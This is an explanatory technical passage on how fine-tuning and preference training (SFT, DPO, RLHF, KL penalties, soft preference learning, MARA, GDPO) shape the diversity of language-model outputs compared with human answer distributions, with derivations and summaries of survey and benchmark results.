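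For a model that simply reproduces the shares in its sample, Skobelev and colleagues derive an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1/C(p)-1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples for that particular prompt. With 100 examples, the expected ratio is 1.007 for a 70/30 question and 1.99 for a prompt with 100 equally common answers. Multiple-choice questions therefore need far less data than open-ended ones. The formula isn't exact for a neural network, which can also learn about one prompt from examples of another.

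Each time a model is retrained on its own outputs, the answers are sampled again. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this process as a random walk whose steps get smaller as the samples get larger. An answer that drops to zero can't come back, because the model no longer produces it. For models that reproduce the share of each answer in their training sample, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that an answer with $\lambda$ copies in the original data survives $k$ rounds with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. For ten rounds, this lower bound is about 18 per cent for an answer that began with two copies and nearly 100 per cent for one that began with 200.

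The danger is greatest when model outputs replace all the human data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews proofs that variety is then inevitably lost, whatever the model's capacity. The paper also reports an argument that speakers of less common languages and marginalised communities may be affected earlier. The proofs do not apply when some of the original answers are kept in every round, which is a form of replay.

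### Why more data brings variety closer to the target

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the forward KL divergence from the population to the model limits the error in collision probability:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The collision probability is the chance that two independently drawn answers match. The probability of any event under two distributions over pairs differs by at most their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each pair. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence for a pair of independent answers is twice that for one answer, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence for one answer.

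A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the error to 0.1. The divergence must be measured against the whole population, so a low training loss does not guarantee a small error if the model has memorised a small sample. The bound is also weak for long outputs, because the divergence adds up over the words. Once the total exceeds 1, the bound allows any collision probability.

### Small transformers on synthetic languages

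Measuring the three terms of the decomposition requires a known target and many training runs, so Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages in which they could calculate the probability of every next symbol. For each language, they trained 10,000 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), 100 at each of 100 sample sizes.

In one language, the networks started from random settings and spread their probability widely. Their outputs were still too varied at the smallest sample size, because the negative alignment term outweighed the other two. The outputs were too repetitive at most of the larger sizes.

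In the other language, the networks started with a strong preference for 32 common symbols. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, their average collision ratio was about 4.5. The main cause was variance, as different runs concentrated on different symbols. The initial preference doesn't explain the ratio, because the alignment term was negative at 500 sequences. That term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and never accounted for more than 31 per cent of the excess. The languages and network sizes also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

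### Four models on three surveys

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on the US General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt described a person's demographics, such as age, sex, region and education, and asked for one option. The target answer was one given by a real respondent.

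They read the model's probabilities for the listed options directly, so no sampling noise entered on the model's side. For the human side, they counted matching answers among pairs of different respondents, using only combinations of question and group with at least 60 answers. There were 18,270 such combinations in the GSS and about 8,000 in each of the other surveys. The table shows median collision ratios for two of the surveys:

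| Model | GSS, before | GSS, highest during the test | GSS, all data | WVS, before | WVS, highest during the test | WVS, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 2.92 | 2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 across all three surveys. The smaller Qwen model started close to 1, but a little fine-tuning made it worse. On the GSS, its ratio rose to 2.22, so it lost more than half of its effective options before recovering. A developer with only a small dataset could do better by not fine-tuning such a model.

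With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. On the GSS, 3,000 examples is about one for every six combinations of question and group, so the models can't have learned each group's shares by counting. They must have transferred something between questions and groups, perhaps including how widely people's answers tend to vary.

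### Computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs are almost never identical, so the researchers replaced exact matches with a similarity score. They converted each program into a tree that shows its structure and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The score is 1 for identical trees and falls as the number of edits grows. The bound above also holds for such scores.

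Before fine-tuning, two models were above the human level and two were below it. On problems with usable programs both before and after fine-tuning, training on all the data moved the median ratio from 1.64 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 4B, from 0.74 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.5 2B, and from 0.84 to 1.00 for Qwen 3.5 4B. The ratio for Gemma 2 2B barely changed, from 1.04 to 0.97.

The evidence here is weaker than for the surveys. The comparison included only programs that followed Python's grammar, which made up 13.5 per cent of Qwen 3.5 4B's outputs before fine-tuning and 89.7 per cent afterwards. This difference in which outputs qualified could explain some of the model's apparent change in variety.

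### A ratio of 1 can hide the wrong answers

A 70/30 split and a 30/70 split both have a collision probability of 0.58. A model that reverses the majority and the minority therefore gets a perfect ratio of 1.

The ratio is also insensitive to rare answers, because squaring makes small shares tiny. Suppose people split 50/48/2 between three options. If a model drops the last option and scales up the other two, its collision ratio is only 1.04. Every median came within 10 per cent of 1, but that doesn't show that answers held by 2 per cent of people survived.

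Skobelev and colleagues also report that, with all the training data, the median total variation distance fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11, which means the model put about 6 to 11 per cent of its probability on the wrong options for a typical question and group. The distance kept falling as the training data grew, so the models were still learning which answers people give after the overall variety of answers looked right.

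The median KL divergence fell from a range of 0.29 to 8.24 to a range of 0.012 to 0.045. To avoid infinite values, Skobelev and colleagues raised any model probability below one in ten million to that level. Dropping the 2 per cent option in the example would then give a divergence of about 0.22, well above the final medians, so complete loss of such an answer was not typical. But reducing it from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would give a divergence of only 0.028, which is within the final range, so the medians can't rule out a severe reduction in rare answers.

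These comparisons used the answers of all respondents, including those in the training data. The median ratios were still close to 1, at 1.03 to 1.08, when the comparison included only people whose answers were not used in training or validation. The total variation distance was larger, at 0.19 to 0.28, but some combinations had only five human answers, so much of that distance could be sampling noise in the human answers.

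Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's outputs more random, can also bring the collision ratio to 1, but it flattens the whole distribution and cannot change which answer is most common. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) compared this with SFT on questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Jo used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into another. Putting probability on "likely" instead of "very likely" therefore counts as a smaller error than putting it on "very unlikely". A single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, while SFT reduced it to 0.13 on questions outside the training data.

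### Training on the most common answer

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested what happens when the training data leave out minority answers, using 3,229 Pew questions and 22 groups of Americans. They trained one version of Llama 2 7B on each group's full distribution of answers and another on only each group's most common answer. On questions from other Pew surveys, the original model's average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.173. Training on the most common answer reduced it only to 0.163, while training on the full distribution reduced it to 0.106.

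Copying each answer into the data in proportion to its share worked almost as well, with a distance of 0.107 for 100 copies per question. This is expected in theory because ordinary SFT on individual answers has the same optimum as SFT on their shares. A developer who cleans a dataset by keeping only the best answer to each question removes minority answers before training begins.

Fine-tuning helped all 22 groups, closing between 38 and 54 per cent of the gap to the minimum distance, which is the distance that chance alone would produce when the human respondents are resampled. Suh and colleagues gave every group the same number of training examples, including Hindus and Muslims, who each made up less than 1 per cent of respondents in one of the surveys. Even so, the remaining distance was about 0.16 for those two groups and 0.10 for white respondents, partly because the small groups' targets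 were noisier.

### New questions and single-answer predictions

A model answering a question outside its training data must use related questions to infer the share of people who would give each answer. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models did better on new countries than on new questions. However, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), a model trained on 2.9 million individual responses came 26 per cent closer to human distributions in studies it hadn't seen.

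One result appears to contradict Skobelev and colleagues. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested it on six others. SFT raised accuracy from 38 to 53 per cent but reduced the standard deviation of the model's answers from 73 to 68 per cent of the human value.

However, Ziaei gave the model a description of each respondent and recorded only its most likely answer, so the test didn't measure the model's full distribution. Even if the model had correctly learned that people with a certain description split 70/30, the test would record the majority answer for all of them. For example, on the question of how important family is, the SFT model predicted the same answer for practically everyone, and was right for 90 per cent of respondents. The other 10 per cent's answers were missing from the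 results, whatever probability the model gave them.

The optimum for cross-entropy training is the full distribution of answers for each description. Ziaei argues that it is the average answer, and that the training therefore narrows the spread, but the average is the optimum for squared error. Random sampling from the SFT model would have shown whether it had learned the full distribution, but Ziaei tried random sampling only on the models trained with DPO, where it restored little of the lost spread.

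A developer who trains a model on answers in the right proportions but then always uses its most likely answer will still lose the minority answers.

### When the sample is skewed

SFT also copies a sample's skew. To see how closely, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) compared fine-tuned models with the raw training sample in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. Across five survey datasets, the sample's average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.135. Three models given ordinary fine-tuning had average distances between 0.119 and 0.139, so they were hardly closer to the full survey than their training sample was.

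To improve on the sample, Huang and colleagues added a stage that learns how answers change with one characteristic, such as living in a city, and pools this information over many groups. The distance fell to between 0.103 and 0.113. Pooling helps small groups most, because their own answers are too few to give reliable shares. But it relies on a characteristic shifting answers in roughly the same way in every group.

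A developer who knows each group's true share of the population can correct a skewed sample with weights. Suppose 70 per cent of a town lives in the centre and wants a cinema, while 30 per cent lives on the outskirts and wants a swimming pool. If 900 of the 1,000 people in the sample live in the centre, unweighted SFT would teach the model to choose the pool 10 per cent of the time, although 30 per cent of the town wants it.

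*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) gives the standard correction, in which each group's weight is its population share divided by its sample share. Here the weights are 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, for the centre and 0.3/0.1, or 3.0, for the outskirts. Multiplying each example's loss by its weight gives

$$-0.9\cdot\frac{0.7}{0.9}\log(1-m)-0.1\cdot\frac{0.3}{0.1}\log m=-0.7\log(1-m)-0.3\log m,$$

where $m$ is the model's probability of choosing the pool. This loss is lowest at $m=0.3$, the population's share.

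The correction costs precision. The effective sample size, which *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) uses to measure this cost, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times0.78^2+100\times3^2}\approx 692,$$

using the unrounded weight for the centre. The 1,000 examples are worth about as much as 692 from a representative sample. If only 10 people in the sample lived on the outskirts, their weight would be 30 and the effective size would fall to about 105.

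Weights also can't add information about the smaller group. If 2 per cent of people on the outskirts wanted a library instead, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of the 100 respondents from there mentioned it, and tripling the weight of those respondents' answers wouldn't add it. Nor do weights correct for differences between the people in a group who respond and those who don't. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

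Suh and colleagues used Pew's weights to calculate each group's shares, so their targets estimate the views of the wider population. But Skobelev and colleagues used unweighted answers, so their ratios of about 1 show agreement with the people who took part.

If a group has no respondents, weighting can't help, because the formula for the group's weight divides by zero. Suh and colleagues found large improvements for age groups that never appeared as a label in training, but people of those ages had answered the surveys, and their answers were in the data under other labels, such as their sex or political party. The result shows that a model can learn to separate people who are already in the data, not that SFT can recover the views of people who never took part.

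## When raters disagree: how an 80 per cent majority becomes nearly 100

Suppose that 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a developer uses SFT to train a model on their survey answers, the best possible model gives A 80 per cent of the time. If the developer instead trains on the same people's comparisons of the two answers, the best possible model may give A 99.9999 per cent of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use this example in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* to explain why preference training makes a model's outputs less varied.

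### Where the amplification comes from

Preference training first turns the raters' votes into rewards. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer A, and let $s=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ be the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The average loss over many comparisons is

$$-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s).$$

This has the same form as the SFT loss for two outcomes, so it is lowest when $s=p$. The reward gap is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.39 for an 80/20 split. So far, the rewards reproduce the raters' split exactly.

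The distortion enters in the next step, because the exact solution for the trained model divides the reward gap by β. Putting the gap into the earlier formula for the ratio of two outputs gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 stay at 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises them to the tenth power, which is about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues put the usual choices of β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's share of A is:

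| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same effect makes a model use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when raters don't care which. That requires slightly uneven votes and a very small β.

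The formula extends to more than two answers if the raters' choices fit the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chance of picking an answer from the whole list is proportional to $e^{r}$. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about how to reduce income inequality, with four options that 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of people choose. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the trained model would pick the first option about 99.996 per cent of the time, although 45 per cent of people chose a different one.

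Collecting more comparisons doesn't bring the model closer to 80 per cent. A poll of 100 raters might by chance give 72 or 88 votes for A instead of 80, but with any of these results the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives A more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A million raters would establish the 80 per cent very precisely, and the optimal model would still give A 99.9999 per cent of the time. Skobelev and colleagues contrast this with SFT, where more human answers brought the model closer to the population.

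*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output some probability if the reference model does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. But that probability can be tiny. In the 80/20 example, someone who asked the model 1,000 times would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing answer B even once.

Setting β to 1 would stop the amplification but bring back the reference model's bias. If the reference model gives A only 10 per cent of the time, the odds of A become $\frac19\times4$, so the trained model gives A 31 per cent of the time even though 80 per cent of raters prefer it.

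### Soft preference learning

The divergence penalty does two things at once, which becomes visible when one splits it:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi\log\pi$ rewards variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is high when the model produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model and removes most of the reward for variety.

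Slocum and colleagues' repair, soft preference learning, gives the entropy its own weight, written here as $\eta$, and leaves β on the cross-entropy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\eta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution follows from the same steps as before, with the odds

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\eta}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

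With $\eta=1$, the raters' odds pass through unchanged and a small β makes the reference model's odds almost irrelevant. With $\eta=\beta$, the method is ordinary preference training. A version of DPO has the same optimum and needs only a small change to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

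Raising $\eta$ acts like applying a higher temperature, $\eta/\beta$, to whole answers. The usual temperature setting flattens the probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, so small risks add up over an answer. If it raises the chance of a nonsense token from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one rises from 18 to 87 per cent. A temperature on whole answers doesn't change which answers are more probable than others.

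Slocum and colleagues tested this on the language model Mistral 7B, with β = 0.1 and preference data about helpful and harmless replies. They generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then plotted three measures of variety against three of quality. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine combinations, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six. Quality still fell at high settings, though the text stayed mostly readable.

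They also trained models on a broader preference dataset and tested them on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of school-level problems solved, with both temperatures at 1.1:

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature | Soft preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Medium, one attempt | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Hard, one attempt | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
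| Hard, best of 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

Variety helps when the model has many attempts at a hard problem and something can check the answers. For a single attempt at an easy problem, it lowered the score by about ten points.

These experiments don't show that a model can reproduce an 80/20 split among raters. At β = 0.1, a whole-answer temperature of 1.1 means $\eta=0.11$, and the formula turns 80 per cent into more than 99.99. A temperature of 2, which Slocum and colleagues used for their sample stories, gives 99.9 per cent. The model approaches the raters' shares only at temperatures near 10, and Slocum and colleagues found the best balance of quality and variety at lower temperatures.

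### Preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask which penalty would make a model reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version of preference training with a separate reward model. They add the penalty to the reward as an unknown function $R(\pi)$ and solve for it.

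For a list of possible answers with probabilities $\pi_i$, training maximises $\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$. Because the probabilities must sum to one, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ has to be the same for every answer at the optimum. The desired model has $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i}$, so $r_i=\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Together these conditions require

$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}.$$

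The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants don't affect the solution, so the objective reduces to the expected reward plus the entropy, $\mathbb{E}[r]+H(\pi)$. This is soft preference learning with $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0$.

For 80 per cent of raters preferring A, the formulas give these shares of A:

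| Method | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 1 | 80% | 31% |
| Soft preference learning, η = 1, β = 0.1 | 80% | 76% |
| Preference matching | 80% | 80% |

Removing the reference model can make a language model produce mostly nonsense. Suppose a sensible answer has a reward 10 points above a nonsensical one, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely. If there are a million nonsensical texts for each sensible one, the model still produces nonsense 98 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues found this problem with OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, was about 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with the ordinary penalty.

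They therefore limit the matching to outputs whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold. Outputs below the threshold keep the ordinary penalty. This keeps the text readable, but a minority answer that is already very unlikely under the reference model may not get its proper share.

To test the method, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses per prompt and calculated the model's probability of each relative to the other. They then measured the KL divergence from these probabilities to the reward model's. With β = 1, as their theory requires, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. Their headline improvement for OPT, from 1.16 to 0.68, used β = 0.1. At that setting they divide the rewards by β, which sharpens the raters' preferences again.

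A divergence of 1.57 is still large. A model would get the same score if it always put all its probability on an answer to which the reward model gives 21 per cent. The figure is an average, so the match could be good on many prompts and very bad on others. For Llama, the method also raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6 and lengthened responses from 108 tokens to 254. The measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to increase variety.

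Length may explain part of the difficulty. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually assigns one of two responses a far higher probability than the other, possibly because each additional token lowers a text's probability. Fifty extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, make a response about $10^{15}$ times less likely, whatever opinion it expresses.

Matching raters' preferences between individual texts perfectly would not guarantee that the model matches their opinions either. If raters like tea and coffee equally, but the model can suggest coffee in three acceptable ways and tea in only one, giving the four texts equal probability makes it suggest coffee 75 per cent of the time.

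### Reversing the KL penalty

Since reverse KL is known as mode-seeking, an obvious idea is to penalise forward KL instead. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives what happens. If training maximises reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the optimum is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the 80/20 raters and an even reference model, the minority answer's share is:

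| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.4% |

The forward penalty keeps the minority's share much higher in this example, but still far below 20 per cent at the usual values of β. It doesn't correct the reference model's bias, because two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio under either penalty. Xiao and colleagues prove that this bias also persists under a wider family of penalties called f-divergences. Unlike SFT, training with the forward penalty doesn't minimise a forward KL divergence towards a fixed target.

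GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with the reverse penalty and β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that began with equal probability. An error in the reward model could easily create an advantage of 0.1.

### Rescaling the rewards

If both the reference probabilities and the rewards are known, it is possible to calculate when two outputs will end up equally likely. Setting their ratio to 1 gives

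$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

This is the bonus calculated earlier for pictures of women doctors. GX-Chen and colleagues automate it in a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch, they take all outputs whose reward reaches a threshold and choose the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, $z$. Every good output $y$ then receives the new reward

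$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the exact solution, the reference probability of $y$ cancels, and all good outputs become equally likely. Outputs below the threshold keep their rewards.

MARA doesn't reproduce the raters' shares. If answers A and B both pass the threshold, the 80/20 split becomes 50/50. If only A passes, the usual amplification still applies to B. The method suits tasks where an answer is either good enough or not.

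In one such task, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs wrote both about equally often and still used the required format.

They also trained a smaller Qwen model on users' conversations and tested it on creative questions. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning method:

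| | Original | GRPO | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | 10.9 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Reward from another model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |

MARA kept almost all of the training reward and scored higher on the second reward model. The evidence on variety is weaker. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the small gain with reverse KL could be due to chance, and variety of meaning stayed below the original model's level with every method. In a drug-design test, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules (6,834 compared with 6,569), but they fell into fewer structurally different groups (59 compared with 67).

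### Common answers get more training

The target distribution may not fully explain the collapse in the 1-or-2 task. Equal rewards should preserve the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so one number would disappear completely only if the original model already strongly favoured the other. Another possible cause is that gradient ascent gives a common outcome larger updates than an equally good rare one, an effect that Sinha and colleagues found.

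For example, suppose a model is trained without a divergence penalty. At the start, it gives two correct answers 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. When training has reduced the wrong answer to 1 per cent, the ratio between the correct answers has risen from 2:1 to about 4:1. When the wrong answer is down to 0.1 per cent, the ratio is about 10:1. A divergence penalty would pull the ratio back, but only weakly if β is small.

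Sinha and colleagues' correction is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. Training treats that probability as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. With softmax logits, the push on outcome $i$ becomes

$$r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$. The shares therefore settle in proportion to the rewards. In the example, the two correct answers would end at 50 per cent each.

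In practice, the method estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurs in a group of sampled outputs. Sinha and colleagues combined it with GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known set of valid answers. The share of valid answers that the model found rose from 16 to 44 per cent in causal inference, from 32 to 90 per cent in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10 to 61 per cent in finding logical rules.

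Counts from small groups are noisy. With groups of four, the model found only 18 per cent of the valid answers in causal inference. Outcomes are harder to count in free-form text, because two essays almost never match and someone has to decide which essays count as the same outcome.

Rewards learned from raters pose a further problem because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 describe the same 80/20 split as 2.39 and 1, but inverse probability scaling would turn the first pair into 100/0 and the second into about 70/30. To get 80/20 from both pairs, a developer would first have to convert each reward $r$ to $e^r$, which gives values in a ratio of 4 to 1.

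### When the majority answer is the right one

A model should not always reproduce the raters' split. If 80 per cent of raters pick the correct solution to a sum and 20 per cent make a mistake, a model that matches them will be wrong a fifth of the time. Xiao and colleagues aim to reproduce the split only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of this is probably random error. They think amplifying the majority somewhat may help because it works like a majority vote.

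Even when tastes differ, always giving the majority answer can please more people than varying the answer to match the split. In the 80/20 example, a model that always gives A satisfies 80 per cent of users. A model that gives A 80 per cent of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$, or 68 per cent. But the first model disappoints the same 20 per cent of users every time.

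*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* similarly defends RLHF as a reasonable way to maximise users' average satisfaction. Earlier work had shown that RLHF could fall exponentially far short of the best possible average when users' preferences differ. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the reference model and the source of the compared answers, rather than to RLHF itself. This defence concerns average satisfaction, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to represent the range of opinion, as in a simulated survey.

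So developers need to know why raters disagree, and they can't learn this from an 80 to 20 total. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem*, distinguish genuine preferences from three other things that a vote can record: an answer from someone who has no opinion, a preference formed only when asked, and an effect of how the question is put. They argue that developers should check for these before deciding how to combine the votes. One simple check would be to ask the same raters twice. If the same fifth choose B both times, the split probably reflects a stable difference, but if different people choose B each time, much of it is probably noise. Methods that estimate the proportions of groups within a population also depend on this distinction.

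### Raters prefer familiar text

Some rater errors don't average out. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in preference datasets that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias and connect to well-established findings in psychology. In Skobelev and colleagues' summary, annotators prefer responses to which the base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would therefore still give conventional answers higher scores.

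The effect on the trained model can be large. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters add a small bonus of $c\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for familiarity. The exact solution is then

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2. If the reference model gives the familiar answer 90 per cent of the time, the trained model gives it about 99 per cent of the time. If raters compared the two answers directly, this bias would split their votes only about 55 to 45, which a developer could easily mistake for a slight difference in quality.

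Zhang and colleagues change the prompt instead of the training. They ask the model to write out a probability distribution over possible answers, which can restore some of the variety that asking for a single answer suppresses.

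## Two methods that aim at a population's proportions

When raters split 80/20, ordinary preference training produces a model that almost always gives the majority's answer. Two methods try to preserve the split. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on the proportions directly, which requires knowing what each person believes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the proportions from anonymous comparisons.

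### What happens when pairs conflict

Suppose a survey asks how well the European Union has responded to climate change. People who approve prefer a favourable text and people who disapprove prefer a critical one, so the preference data contain the same two texts ranked in both orders. Yao and colleagues argue that such pairs cancel each other in the DPO loss and leave the model skewed towards the majority.

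The pairs cancel at only one value of $h$, the margin inside the DPO loss (the reward of the favourable text minus that of the critical one). If a share $p$ of raters prefers the favourable text, gradient descent pushes $h$ in proportion to $p-\sigma(h)$. Training starts at $h=0$, so with a 50/50 split the push is zero and the model doesn't move. With an 80/20 split the push starts at 0.3 and falls to zero at the margin of 1.39 calculated earlier.

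For the other 20 per cent, the text they chose now has a lower reward than the one they rejected. Yao and colleagues observed during training that the margin between the chosen and rejected texts' rewards grew for pairs in which the most common opinion won, while for the least common opinion it was negative and kept falling.

Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO fails minorities. But each text has only one reward, so two groups that disagree can't both have a positive margin. Even a model that reproduced the 80/20 split perfectly could have a margin of −1.39 for the minority. The harm to the minority comes from dividing the margin by β, which they set to 0.1.

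### Predicting a belief before writing the answer

Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), splits each answer into two steps. The model first predicts a belief $b$, such as "very bad job", and then writes a text $y$ that expresses it:

$$p_\theta(y|x)=\sum_b p_\theta(b|x)\,p_\theta(y|b,x).$$

Each step has its own loss. The calibration loss trains the choice of belief:

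$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b|x)\,\|\,p^*(b|x)\big)-\log p_\theta(b|x).$$

Here $p^*$ is the target distribution, which can be the population's actual shares or shares chosen for fairness. The KL term compares the model's probabilities for all beliefs with the target. The other term is the ordinary SFT loss for the belief in one training example. If beliefs appear in the data in the target proportions, both terms are lowest when the model matches the target. The calibration loss is therefore close to SFT on survey answers, except that its KL term also uses all the shares at once.

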